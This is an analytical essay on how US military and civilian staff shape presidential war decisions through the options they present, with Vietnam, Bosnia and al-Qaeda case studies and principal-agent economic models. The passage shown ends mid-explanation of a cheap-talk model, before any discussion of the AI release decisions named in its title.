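# How military staff shape presidents' decisions through the options they present, and what this implies for AI release decisions

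## How do military options reach a president?

The US president decides whether, where and for what purpose the armed forces fight, but seldom devises the options. Military officers and civilian officials design them, work out how many troops each would take, and describe its likely cost, length and danger. The president then chooses from this set, called the option menu. Planners call each worked-out way of reaching an objective a course of action. An estimate is a figure or judgement about its cost, duration or chance of success. A president without military experience has few ways to check an estimate, and may never learn which courses of action were dropped before the briefing.

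The president has formal authority here, which is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome, often lies with whoever has the relevant information.

### The people who build the menu

Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, orders run from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, senior officers who each direct American forces in one region or for one function. Advice passes through more people on its way to the president. Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes (2016) describe that process in *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that draws on planning doctrine and interviews with former officials and officers.

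The National Security Council is the body closest to the president. It brings together the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, and the national security adviser. Its staff, who numbered about 400 in 2016, pass the president's questions to departments and organise the meetings where those departments debate policy. The staff cannot give orders to a department, because only the president or the department's own head has that authority.

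The secretary of defense heads the Pentagon and has a civilian staff who review war plans in detail before the secretary approves them. The secretary also has reason to settle disputes within the Pentagon. A former senior official told Davidson and colleagues that the Pentagon's civilians and officers tried to agree before going to the White House because their two votes would otherwise cancel out. Collins (2020), in *Preparing Senior Officers and Their Counterparts for Interagency National Security Decisionmaking*, writes from his own years in the Pentagon that the secretary and the top general typically arrived with a single position. This is sensible bureaucratic practice, but it may keep a president from hearing a disagreement that would have pointed to another option.

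The top military officer is the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the body made up of the heads of the armed services. By law, the chairman is the president's principal military adviser but commands no forces. How much the chairman's advice counts varies with their personal relationship. The officers of the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman, know which units are available worldwide and what a deployment to one region would take away from the others.

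The planners with detailed knowledge of a region work in the combatant commands. Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, employed more than a hundred of them in 2013. These planners have a poor knowledge of the competing demands on the force, so a commander may ask, in good faith, for more troops than the country can spare. Combatant commanders also do not sit on the deputies committee, the meeting of second-ranking officials that makes many of the significant policy decisions, so they are somewhat removed from the political and economic considerations that weigh on the White House.

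A good set of options needs both kinds of knowledge, and the system does not reliably combine them. Davidson and colleagues report that the Joint Staff often passes a White House request straight to the regional command, and that National Security Council staff are often tempted to bypass the Joint Staff. Either way, the president can get one commander's view without learning whether the troops are available or what risks their absence would create in another region.

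### One request, step by step

When a president asks what the armed forces could do, for example, to protect civilians in a foreign civil war, the officers who answer will follow Joint Publication 5-0, the military's planning manual. The edition dated 1 July 2025, which the Air Command and Staff College uses in *Joint Campaigning* (2026), a course syllabus for mid-career officers, divides planning into four functions: analysing strategic guidance, developing a concept, developing the plan and evaluating it. Commanders may depart from the manual. Since 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* page has described doctrine as official advice, with the commander's judgement paramount. In practice, following it is a strong habit, because officers learn the same basic sequence early and repeat it at every rank.

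Ideally, before planning begins, the National Security Council has worked out what the country wants and the president has named an end state, meaning the conditions that should hold when the operation is over. The secretary of defense sends a directive to the Joint Chiefs, the Joint Staff refines it, and the regional command receives it. Planners there then carry out mission analysis, in which they study the situation, define the problem and write a mission statement. They might turn "protect civilians" into "keep government aircraft out of the north". This already settles a good deal, because the planners will now look only for ways to keep aircraft out of the north.

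Next they develop courses of action. Collins lists three tests that each must pass:

- suitability: would it get the job done?
- feasibility: do the armed forces have the means to carry it out?
- acceptability: would the public and the country's allies accept it?

Officers are well placed to apply the first two tests, but the third is an odd one for a military staff to judge. A planner who drops an option because he expects voters or allies to reject it has made a political forecast for the president before the president has seen the option. Collins adds that the Defense Department can be reluctant to offer options that haven't been through these tests, so if a colonel decides that an idea fails one of them, it may well go no further.

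The planners then war-game the candidate courses of action, playing each one through against the opponent's likely responses to test whether the available forces could execute it and whether it would achieve the objective. After they compare the candidates, the commander sends the Joint Staff a recommended course of action with possible alternatives. The Joint Staff compares the troops and equipment it requires with the worldwide pool. The secretary's civilian staff assesses it with the command, and the secretary approves it.

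Civilians also take part between the first step and the last. The Lightning Press' *Joint Operation Planning*, an extract from a commercial handbook on the doctrine, describes in-progress reviews at which civilian and military leaders go over the planning assumptions, the objectives, the acceptable level of risk and the decisions still due from the secretary of defense. These reviews mostly help a secretary who has time for them, and are less useful to a White House official who has to brief the president the next day.

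How far the staff work up a plan varies, and doctrine distinguishes four levels of detail:

- A commander's estimate explores possible courses of action in the broadest terms.
- A base plan describes the design of the operation and the forces involved, without computing exact force levels.
- A concept plan is the lighter form of a full war plan.
- An operation plan is the heavier form.

The last two typically include a schedule of which units move when, and with what logistical support. The schedule takes a great deal of labour to produce, and it lets a planner say with confidence that an option can be carried out. A briefing page can list an option backed by months of calculation beside one based on an afternoon's judgement, and the difference is easy to miss.

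### Objectives first, or options first?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* defines joint planning as the process of "determining how to implement strategic guidance". Under that definition, the guidance comes first. But presidents tend to want to know what is possible, and what they would have to give up for it, before they say what they are trying to achieve.

Davidson (2013), in *Civil‐Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making*, described the exchange between presidents and the military as a broken dialogue. She argued that their quarrels have an institutional cause deeper than the clashes of personality or politics they often resemble. Officers plan in the expectation of a kind of guidance that civilians do not supply, and the resulting options lack the creativity a president needs. Her later paper with Brooking and Fernandes describes a chicken-and-egg problem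 in which planners must know an operation's purpose to estimate what it would require, but a president needs that estimate to choose the purpose sensibly. A president willing to protect a whole country with 5,000 troops might settle for protecting one city if the whole country would take 100,000.

General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in a 2015 interview quoted by Collins that officers spend decades learning to start from a clear objective and then draw up three courses of action, of high, medium and low risk: "We pick the middle risk option and execute." He saw almost no chance that an elected official would start with a well-crafted objective, because an official's first instinct is to ask what the options are. He thought officers were the ones who had to adapt.

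Civilians and military officers easily mistake each other's habits for bad faith. Collins retells a case from the writer Rosa Brooks in which civilian White House staff wanted options for a possible operation in Sudan. The officers asked for assumptions, constraints and desired end states. The civilians concluded that the Pentagon was being difficult and perhaps did not care about Sudan, while the officers wondered whether the civilians knew what they wanted.

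Sometimes the standoff produces no options. A former official told Davidson and colleagues that when George W. Bush was considering intervening to stop the killing in Darfur, military advisers refused to discuss options without a formal order to plan. Civilian officials never issued one because they assumed it would leak immediately.

### Where officers' expectations come from

Many scholars trace the officers' side of this to Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State*, a 1950s book still central to military education. Huntington asked how a democracy could keep a powerful army obedient without making it worse at fighting. His answer was objective control, in which civilian leaders set policy and decide whether to fight. Officers, as professionals with their own expertise, decide how to conduct the campaign, and in exchange for that freedom they stay out of politics.

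An officer who has absorbed this model sees a president's request for a fourth option, or for the reasoning behind a troop figure, as interference in professional work, and sees committing troops without a clear end state as a failure to do the civilian's share. Memories of the Vietnam War, when Lyndon Johnson pored over target lists for individual air strikes, hardened this view. A former Joint Staff planner mockingly told Davidson and colleagues that it leads to a commander presenting a finished plan and a president saying thank you and doing as the commander advises.

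Admirers of objective control point to the Gulf War of 1991, in which the White House left the campaign almost entirely to General Norman Schwarzkopf and the fighting ended quickly with few American casualties. Davidson and colleagues note that Schwarzkopf then went into the cease-fire talks without clear guidance from the White House and agreed to let the Iraqi army keep flying its helicopters, which inadvertently enabled the killing of thousands of Shia and Kurdish rebels. Cease-fire terms involve both policy and military detail, and a strict division of labour left nobody in charge of decisions where the two overlapped.

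Huntington's own share of the blame is less certain. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy*, written by an officer with experience of White House policy meetings, argues that his theory has matched American practice in only a few cases, yet has taught generations of officers to feel entitled to autonomy. It also links the theory to the fashion for "best military advice", officers' phrase for the single recommendation they consider professionally right, though the law requires only military advice. The article concedes that showing a causal link would take more careful empirical work. Officers who had never read Huntington might still plan from objectives to options, because moving a division takes that kind of planning.

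### How a narrow menu can arise innocently

Doctrine calls for several courses of action, but Davidson and colleagues found that staff often have time to plan only one thoroughly, so they add less detailed "high" and "low" variants of it. Alternative end states get little consideration. Once planners have built a deployment schedule for one operation, they can sketch a larger and a smaller version with fairly little extra work. A plan with a different purpose would require them to start again, while also keeping their other war plans up to date. The president therefore receives three options with the same aim, and can change the number of troops but has no worked-out way to pursue a different goal.

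The constraint is tighter in emergencies, when officers switch to crisis planning. According to The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, they may then run the usual steps simultaneously to save time. They start from an existing plan if they have one. When they don't, it is often because presidents and their staffs, worried about leaks, put off the formal request until they expect to use force, or told commanders not to plan for the event at all. One retired senior officer recalled that when the request finally came, the military replied, "we don't have a plan because you prevented us from planning!"

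Caution also pushes troop estimates upwards. Officers who have to give a number without the usual analysis choose a high one to be safe. A former member of the State Department's policy planning staff complained that the choice always came down to "nonintervention or World War III". Estimates from 1992 that intervening in Bosnia would take 400,000 troops paralysed the Clinton administration. Davidson and colleagues attribute such figures to professional ethics, citing Huntington's remark that an officer who errs should err towards overstating the threat, though to a suspicious civilian they look like an attempt to block the operation. Planners also reason that a larger force wins faster and exposes each soldier to less danger, whereas civilians tend to assume that fewer troops mean fewer casualties.

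Syria is their fullest example. The Pentagon began crisis planning in March 2011, using a procedure meant for quick decisions, and kept it running for two years. The National Security Council never formally stated an intention to intervene, and its staff kept asking for new options as events made the old ones useless. After twenty-five months, Dempsey sent the Senate Armed Services Committee the document many civilians had been waiting for, a short public letter with five options, each with its own end state, costs and risks. The letter shows that officers can offer options with genuinely different aims. It is weaker evidence that they can do so quickly, because it drew on two years of analysis.

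Doctrine has changed since Davidson and colleagues wrote. The next edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2017 *Joint Planning*, identified a requirement for combatant commands to provide multiple feasible options. This helps increase the number of options, but it doesn't give staffs more time to plan, and a staff could meet the requirement by offering the same operation in three sizes. Three years later, Collins wrote only that the department had "hopefully" learned to offer a more creative set.

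The innocent explanation, that staff offer narrow menus because they are short of time, is persuasive, but it rests on doctrine and the recollections of participants, many of them unnamed. Nobody in this literature has counted how many menus are narrow, or how many of those were narrow for lack of time. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the menu alone either, because a staff deliberately steering towards one result might produce the same menu as a staff in a hurry, with one well-developed plan between two thin alternatives.

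Some cases are harder to explain innocently. James Steinberg, deputy national security adviser under Clinton, recalled that when the administration sought ways to counter al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide options". Davidson and colleagues attribute this to officers' reluctance to plan without a clearly achievable end state. A shortage of time explains little of it. The administration gave most of the counterterrorism work to the CIA, which operated under different legal limits and weighed the risks differently.

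## In what ways can a staff steer the choice?

Refusing to supply options is a crude way to influence a president, because he can see that he hasn't received what he asked for. Other techniques are harder to notice because he still receives a full set of options. Officers have used these techniques to push presidents both towards and away from using force, and civilian staff use them too.

Nine techniques recur in histories, memoirs and declassified records. Each has an honest counterpart that can look the same to the person being briefed.

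| Technique | What would expose it | Honest practice that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving an option out | An earlier draft contains it, and nobody recorded a reason for removing it | Dropping a plan that could not work |
| Adding a throwaway option | Nobody has worked out how to carry it out | Marking the limits of what the armed forces could do |
| Placing the preferred option in the middle | The outer options shift whenever the preferred one does | Offering a real range of cost and risk |
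| Bundling separable choices | Planners can cost the parts separately when asked | Keeping together steps that depend on each other |
| Inflating or deflating estimates | The planners' own files hold a different figure | Allowing a margin for error |
| Describing inaction as failure | The warning stays the same while conditions change | Reporting that the situation is getting worse |
| Delay | Requests that the staff like move faster | Careful planning, or waiting for clear guidance |
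| A united recommendation | Advisers disagree when the president asks them one by one | Real agreement |
| Leaks and public appeals | The leaker turns out to be someone who wanted to limit the president's choice | Truthful testimony to Congress |

### Which options appear

Staff can easily steer a president by omitting an option, because he will seldom miss one he has never heard of. It is hard to prove that they left it out to steer him, because every staff has to leave some options out. A president who received forty courses of action would be little better off than one who received two. An old draft can show that an option once existed, but it seldom shows why somebody removed it.

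A throwaway option is one that the staff expect the president to reject and include to make another choice look better. The risk is that the president chooses it, as Donald Trump did by some accounts in January 2020, when he ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

Staff can make their favourite option look moderate by putting a throwaway option on each side of it. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts described this practice in *The Irony of Vietnam*, in a passage that appears in The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013). They wrote that policy papers came "loaded with false options", with humiliating defeat at one end, total war at the other and the bureaucracy's compromise in between. Because each step looks moderate, a government can build up an enormous commitment without ever deciding to make one.

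Officials who have seen the device before can discount it. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, used it when he presented his review of Afghanistan policy to Barack Obama's senior advisers in early 2009, and the journalist Bob Woodward reported that "everyone recognized this for the stunt it was". Experiments can test how strongly the middle option attracts people who don't recognise the device. A menu of this shape doesn't prove bad intent, given the training that General Dempsey described.

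Bundling means tying together decisions that a president could take separately. In late 1964, Lyndon Johnson's advisers met to discuss plans for bombing North Vietnam. According to a CIA record of the meeting, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the chiefs felt strongly that the United States should destroy the North's fighter aircraft and fuel stores before starting any long campaign. The military reason was sound, since those fighters could shoot down American pilots. But the proposal also meant a president who wanted to begin with light, gradual strikes would have to begin with heavy ones. A civilian could not judge whether the heavy strikes had to come first without knowing how dangerous the fighters were.

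### How the staff describe the options

A president needs estimates even to settle on a purpose, so estimates influence him before he starts comparing plans. A staff can stop an operation without arguing against it by giving a high estimate, or make an operation attractive by giving a low one.

Planners may also inflate troop requests to protect themselves against expected cuts. A former White House official told Rosa Brooks that planners who believe a mission needs 50,000 troops, and who expect the White House to halve every request, will ask for 100,000. The National Interest considers this more corrosive than the middle-option trick, because neither side then believes that the other's preferred figure is sincere. It also concedes that an outsider can hardly tell whether planners do this. But they do have an incentive, since a planner who asks only for the force he thinks his soldiers need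 may get half of it.

Staff can make action look better than inaction by describing what will collapse if the president does nothing and what he may achieve if he acts. On 27 October 1964 the Joint Chiefs urged strong military action against North Vietnam to prevent the collapse of the American position in Southeast Asia. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, a volume of the Defense Department's once-secret history of the Vietnam War, they had used identical language in August and September. The position had not collapsed in the meantime, which suggests they were repeating a formula more than making a fresh assessment. They may still have been right about the trend. The CIA's *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers* (1964), written for the agency's director the next month, agreed that South Vietnam would eventually collapse without some new course.

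### Pressure around the briefing

Officials call deliberate delay slow-rolling. Rather than refuse the president's request, the staff ask for more guidance, more study or a legal opinion until it is too late to act. In 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the United Nations asked Washington for armoured vehicles for its peacekeepers. American and UN officials spent weeks negotiating the lease, and the vehicles came too late to affect the killing. The Pentagon officials involved may have delayed on purpose, or they may have handled an emergency request like any other contract.

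Such cases are easy to overinterpret. In a review of *The Pentagon's Wars*, Mark Perry's book about quarrels between presidents and the military, War on the Rocks objected that "muttering, sulking, and occasional bureaucratic slow-rolling" did not amount to a war on presidents. That is fair, but such delays can still deprive a president of an option.

A united recommendation hides disagreement from the president and makes it politically harder for him to say no, since he must overrule all his officers at once. Chairmen have differed in how much they valued unity. According to *Chairmen in Crisis*, an official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Chairman Wheeler saw himself as a corporate spokesman whose job was to persuade civilians to accept military advice. President Johnson respected him but kept him at arm's length.

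A declassified memorandum partly shows how staff produce such unity. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Taylor)*, General Maxwell Taylor (1964) told Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara what had happened to a paper on objectives in Southeast Asia. The chiefs had ordered the Joint Staff to rewrite parts of it so that all of them could accept it. The Joint Staff sent the new version to McNamara before every chief had seen it, and Taylor withdrew it when he found that it did not entirely match his own views. This is ordinary committee work, and McNamara did learn that there was a problem. If the new version had satisfied every chief, he might have received an agreed text without ever learning what they had argued about.

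Leaks and public appeals change the political consequences of choosing an option without changing the options themselves. Payne (2023) argues that the public holds the military in such high regard that merely revealing a significant disagreement between a president and his officers may be enough to cause a damaging backlash. An officer therefore doesn't need to threaten anything, because the president can anticipate the effects of a leak himself, as Obama had reason to after a general's request for more troops in Afghanistan reached the press in 2009.

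Some appeals have been more open. At the start of his presidency, Bill Clinton announced that he would end the ban on gay men and lesbians serving openly in the military. According to the military historian Richard Kohn in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States* (2002), the Joint Chiefs floated rumours of resignations, encouraged retired officers to stir up opposition in Congress and among the public, and then more or less openly negotiated a compromise with Clinton. The dispute was not about going to war, but Kohn believes it helped convince the administration that no quarrel with the military was worth having.

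This technique is harder to police because the law allows members of the Joint Chiefs to submit their own recommendations to Congress. An officer who does so may be exercising that right, lobbying against the president, or quite possibly both.

### Vietnam, November 1964

On 1 November 1964 the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, shelled the American air base at Bien Hoa and killed four Americans. Johnson, two days from an election, did not retaliate. He set up a working group to re-examine Vietnam policy and give him alternatives. The surviving papers show, almost week by week, how the group developed those options.

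Civilians led the exercise. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, chaired the group. The State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7* records that he drafted its main options paper with John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense. Vice Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who represented the Joint Chiefs, could object and propose military actions but did not draft the paper.

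The menu had been wider a few weeks earlier. An October paper, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises, offered five options, and three of them involved negotiation:

- continue present policies indefinitely
- maintain systematic military pressure on North Vietnam
- continue present programmes, but wink at negotiations among the Vietnamese
- continue present programmes, but take a negotiating initiative
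- add actions that convey a believable threat of force, then negotiate

On 19 November Secretary of State Dean Rusk briefed Johnson on the group's progress. The planners, he said, had focused on three broad alternatives: a negotiated settlement on any basis obtainable, a sharp increase in military pressure, and something in between. Johnson asked to hear the three again, and this time William Bundy answered. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* (1964), he listed:

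- Option A: continue as at present, with reprisals for any further spectacular attacks
- Option B: a "hard/fast squeeze", meaning systematic attacks of increasing intensity, with negotiation possible but not an immediate goal
- Option C: a slow, controlled squeeze intended to bring about negotiations

The next speaker left out the negotiated settlement, and the memorandum records no one remarking on it. Rusk may have been describing an earlier stage of the work, or describing it badly. Either way, the option involving the least force was gone, and Johnson's choice now ran from reprisals to heavy bombing.

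McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother, warned Johnson that the planners were increasingly focused on the slow squeeze and would continue that way unless he directed otherwise. He also said that the advisers' "devil's advocate" exercise, meant to produce a persuasive case for negotiation and withdrawal, had not advanced. Rusk and William Bundy replied that George Ball, the under secretary of state, had made some progress on it, but Ball turned out to have been busy with other assignments. The memorandum does not show Johnson asking for the missing case. He asked for the military to take part before anyone made firm decisions, because he could not face congressional leaders otherwise.

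By the end of the month the three options had also grown more alike. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, Option A gained some low-level pressure on the North, Option B in effect lost its provision for negotiation, and Option C hardened until it resembled the original Option B. All three now included military pressure on North Vietnam, with terms for negotiation so unrealistic that they ruled out talks for the time being. The history concludes that compromise among the advisers had prevented "any real Presidential choice among viable options".

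Mustin's objections partly explain this. Bundy's early drafts included two fallback positions in case the United States could not achieve its full aims: a compromise and a set of justifications for withdrawal. Mustin protested, citing the Joint Chiefs' view that South Vietnam was critical to the American position in Asia, and the group downgraded both. He also called the intelligence panel too "negative" for doubting that bombing would break North Vietnam's will. The group deferred to him by giving more weight to the military effect of air strikes, but in its final estimate it remained pessimistic about how soon the North's leaders would reconsider.

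There is evidence that this was not a case of an officer bending an estimate. In its comment of 21 November, the CIA called the group's intelligence judgments generally sound and "untrammeled by policy wish". This testimony is useful but not wholly independent, because a CIA officer sat in the group. Mustin's argument was also respectable. He thought that reducing the flow of supplies to the Viet Cong mattered more than persuading Hanoi to stop sending them, and that bombing could reduce that flow.

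The staff's omission of a case for withdrawal looks more like deference to the president than a plot against him. An existing presidential directive committed the United States to an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, and withdrawal would have contradicted it. According to the Pentagon history, the White House was probably also giving the group some guidance, though this could not be established. If so, the staff limited the options to fit what they believed the president wanted, and he then chose among them as though they were the staff's independent view. This still failed Johnson, who had asked for a thorough re-examination and received three options for staying in Vietnam.

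The Joint Chiefs did not get what they wanted either. They favoured much heavier bombing and refused to endorse the group's statement of American interests. Johnson's senior advisers merged Option A with the opening moves of Option C. On 1 December he approved a mild first phase and accepted, in principle, a later campaign of gradually escalating air strikes. He was slow to use even what he had approved. McNamara limited the new air missions over Laos to two a week, and when the Viet Cong bombed an officers' billet in Saigon on 24 December, the administration declined to retaliate despite pleas from the Joint Chiefs and from Taylor, by then ambassador there. The narrow range of options did not force Johnson to escalate that winter, but when he did move to bombing in February 1965, nobody had prepared a serious alternative. According to the Pentagon history, the decision resulted "as much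 from the lack of alternative proposals as from any compelling logic".

Which option the staff preferred is uncertain, even with records this detailed. According to the Pentagon history's chronology, the working group favoured Option B on 17 November, but according to the White House memorandum, the planners were leaning towards Option C two days later.

### Bosnia, 1992

In Bosnia, by contrast, military leaders discouraged intervention. Yugoslavia was breaking up, Bosnian Serb forces were besieging Sarajevo, and many Americans wanted their government to stop the killing. In August 1992 Lieutenant General Barry McCaffrey, an assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that enforcing a ceasefire would take about 400,000 troops. The chairman, General Colin Powell, opposed a limited intervention and explained why that October in a *New York Times* article headlined "Why Generals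 Get Nervous".

Three years later NATO sent about 60,000 troops to Bosnia, roughly a third of them American, to supervise a peace agreement the warring parties had already signed. McCaffrey's estimate was more than six times as high, but it was for imposing a ceasefire on armies that were still fighting. Nobody attempted that, so we don't know how many troops it would have taken or whether his estimate was too high.

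Kohn thinks that in the 1990s the military sometimes vetoed the use of force, or shaped interventions so that the available means determined the ends, which he regards as an indirect veto. Powell's public opposition fits this account, since it gives the officers a motive. Davidson and colleagues' explanation, that officers learn from their professional ethics to err on the high side, fits equally well. An officer who sincerely believed in overwhelming force would have given the same number as one who wanted to frighten the White House.

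The 400,000-troop figure may well have been defensible for the task it described. It misled the debate in Washington because officials treated an estimate for the most demanding version of the mission as the requirement for any intervention in Bosnia. Smaller aims, such as relieving Sarajevo or using air power to bring the Serbs to negotiate, needed their own estimates. NATO's air strikes in 1995 helped produce a settlement, although Croatian and Bosnian ground offensives had changed the military balance by then. This is some evidence that a useful option required far fewer than 400,000 troops, but only weak evidence that it would have worked in 1992.

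### Al-Qaeda, 1998 to 2000

After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998, Clinton fired cruise missiles at its camps in Afghanistan and at a factory in Sudan. He never launched another strike against al-Qaeda. James Steinberg recalled that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not want to provide options, which suggests that Clinton had almost none to choose from.

The final report of the 9/11 Commission (2004) gives a more complicated account. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman, ordered planning for follow-on strikes on the day of the missile launches. Planners later studied other methods, including special forces raids and attacks by gunships, and by 2000 they had a list of thirteen possibilities or combinations. Clinton's officials therefore had options, but too few that officers would recommend. A president without military experience may not feel the difference,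 because it is difficult to order a plan when the officers presenting it also present objections to it.

The objections were serious, because commandos would have had to operate far from any friendly base and information about Osama bin Laden's whereabouts was often uncertain or out of date. Clinton's senior civilian advisers also advised against missile strikes several times in 1998 and 1999 because they doubted the intelligence or feared killing civilians. But a veteran special forces general told the Commission that the military had missed opportunities because it was unwilling to take risks.

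The officers' caution explains more of this case than strategy does, and some of that caution was probably correct. The attacks of 11 September 2001 do not prove that the officers misjudged the raids, which might have failed, killed the wrong people or found an empty camp. Steinberg's complaint also needs care, because critics later blamed the administration he served in for doing too little.

### Why motive is so hard to establish

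In 1964 the Joint Chiefs pressed for more force than Johnson would approve, and in the 1990s their successors resisted interventions that civilians were considering. A preference for large forces and decisive aims would explain both positions, because it favours heavy bombing over gradual escalation, and staying out of Bosnia over sending a few thousand troops. A general preference for war or for peace would not easily explain both.

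That shared preference also makes manipulation hard to detect. Officers who believe that small operations fail will describe them unfavourably in good faith, and the president will hear much the same briefing that a manipulative staff would give him. Kohn, who accuses the armed forces of repeated efforts to frustrate or evade civilian authority, still writes that he detected "no conspiracy". To show manipulation, an investigator would need evidence such as a lower troop estimate that planners withheld, or a note explaining why an option had to be removed. The Vietnam papers include drafts and objections of this kind, which the government preserved and later released. For Bosnia and al-Qaeda, the case for deliberate steering rests much more on participants' later recollections.

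## Why does writing the options give power over the outcome?

A staff can have power over a decision whatever its motives are. Economists have studied the same relationship in firms, universities and local government, where one party has formal authority and another knows more or makes the proposals. Their models leave out most of what makes a war decision hard, but they let us work out where the power comes from and what would remove it. The numbers in the worked examples are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

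### Knowing more than the leader

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the gap between formal and real authority. A leader and a subordinate must pick one project, or none, from several that look alike at first. At least one would be a disaster, so neither will pick without knowing more. Each works to find out what the projects are worth, and learns either everything or nothing. If the leader knows, he picks his own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite, and the leader accepts because he gains from it on average and might do much worse by choosing for himself. If neither knows, they pick no project.

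Suppose the leader learns the facts 30% of the time and his staff, independently, learn them 80% of the time. The leader's choice prevails whenever he knows the facts, so he decides 30% of cases. The staff's choice prevails when only they know the facts, which is 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8). In the remaining 14%, neither side knows. The leader keeps all his formal authority, but the staff decide nearly twice as often as he does. His right to overrule them can change the result only when both sides know the facts, which is 24% of the time.

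A leader can reduce the staff's power by checking more himself, but they will do less research if they expect him to overrule them, because their research benefits them only when he is uninformed. If the burden of research rises with the square of their effort, a leader who raises his own chance of being informed from 30% to 60% cuts theirs from 80% to about 46%.

| Who decides | Leader knows 30% of the time | Leader knows 60% of the time |
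|---|---|---|
| Leader's own choice | 30% | 60% |
| Staff's choice | 56% | 18% |
| Neither knows, so no action | 14% | 22% |

Whether extra checking helps the leader depends on how well the staff's favourite option suits him. If it is worth half as much to him as his own favourite, extra checking raises his expected result from 58% to 69% of the best possible. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, extra checking lowers his expected result from 80% to 76%, not counting the time he spends on it. A president who trusts his staff's aims should therefore check them less, but this can leave him worse off if his trust is misplaced.

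The staff may also have reason not to help the president check. In the model, a subordinate gains from making the leader's research easier only if he values the leader's favourite option highly enough. For example, staff who know the facts 80% of the time will help only if the leader's favourite is worth more than 80% as much to them as their own favourite.

Aghion and Tirole also show that overload and urgency shift real authority downwards, because the leader has less time to learn and approves after a cursory look. They suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate with an unwelcome project might submit it late to reduce the chance of a veto. A leader who understood this would check late proposals most carefully. Even a leader who doesn't know enough to choose the best plan can guard against a harmful one. If one of the plausible projects would harm him and the staff can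 prove which one it is, he can withhold approval until they show that it isn't theirs.

### Making the only offer

Staff can have power even over a leader who knows everything they know. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studied local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level set by law. The paper calls the officials the agenda setter.

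A leader can be in the same position as the voters. Suppose he has no troops in a country and would ideally send 10,000, but his staff want 30,000. He judges any number by its distance from his ideal, so sending 20,000 is as bad to him as sending nobody. If the staff can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they will propose just under 20,000 and he will accept, even if he sees exactly what they are doing. He gets nearly twice the force he wanted and is barely better off than if they had proposed nothing.

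The worse the fall-back, the more power the staff have. A president who wants 10,000 troops in place would accept up to 15,000 if 5,000 were already there, but the staff could not get him to send any more if 10,000 were. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement that voters will approve, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge either way. They also proposed testing the model in Oregon, where school districts could raise a certain sum without a vote, based on what each had spent in 1916. The model predicts higher spending where the 1916 figure was low, because voters there risk losing most of the school budget if they vote no.

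The setter in these cases has no control over the fall-back. In a decision about war, the fall-back is a forecast of what will happen if the president does nothing, and his staff usually write it. Suppose they persuade him that inaction would be as bad as missing his ideal by 20,000. He will now accept offers up to 30,000, so the staff get everything they wanted, even though neither the plans nor his ideal has changed. This is why a warning of collapse, like the one the Joint Chiefs repeated in 1964, can matter so much. An accurate warning has the same effect as an exaggerated one, so the staff's gain is not evidence that they lied.

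A rival offer would quickly end this power. If another adviser proposed 12,000, the leader would prefer it to anything larger, and the staff would have to go below 12,000 to win him back. A president can also ask for the option he wants, which voters in a referendum can't. But the planners who could work out that option often work for the commander who made the first offer. Rosenthal (2012) concedes in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The model fits a president in a crisis, with one developed plan and no time to order another, much better than it fits a review lasting several months.

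An agenda setter who can make one proposal after another may be even more powerful. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under fairly broad conditions, such a setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial status quo is, even when the voters see what she is doing. This works on a group because she can win over different majorities at different votes. A single leader is safer because he can reject every proposal and keep the status quo.

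### Why a biased staff cannot be precise

A leader often has no way to check his staff's estimates about a plan, although the argument so far has assumed that he can trust them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a better-informed adviser can convey when the message itself carries no direct penalty or reward and the two sides want slightly different things. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

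Suppose the right force for a mission is a number between 0 (no troops) and 1 (the largest force available), with every value equally likely. Only the staff know this number. The leader wants to send exactly that force, but the staff want him to send 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the force the leader sends and the force that side wants.

Exact reports can't survive here. If the leader believed them, staff who knew the right number was 0.4 would report 0.5. Once he expected this he would subtract 0.1, so they would add another 0.1, and so on. Vague reports can survive, because with only two messages available a small exaggeration is impossible and a large one overshoots. Call the messages "low" and "high", and let t be the point that divides them:

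1. On hearing "low", the leader knows only that the number lies between 0 and t, so he sends the midpoint, t/2.
2. On hearing "high", he sends the midpoint of the upper range, (1 + t)/2.
3. When the true number is exactly t, the staff must be indifferent between the two messages. They want t + 0.1, so this must lie halfway between the two responses, which is 1/4 + t/2.
4. Solving t + 0.1 = 1/4 + t/2 gives t = 0.3.

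The leader therefore sends 0.15 when he hears "low" and 0.65 when he hears "high". Staff who know the true number is 0.2 want him to send 0.3, but they still report "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

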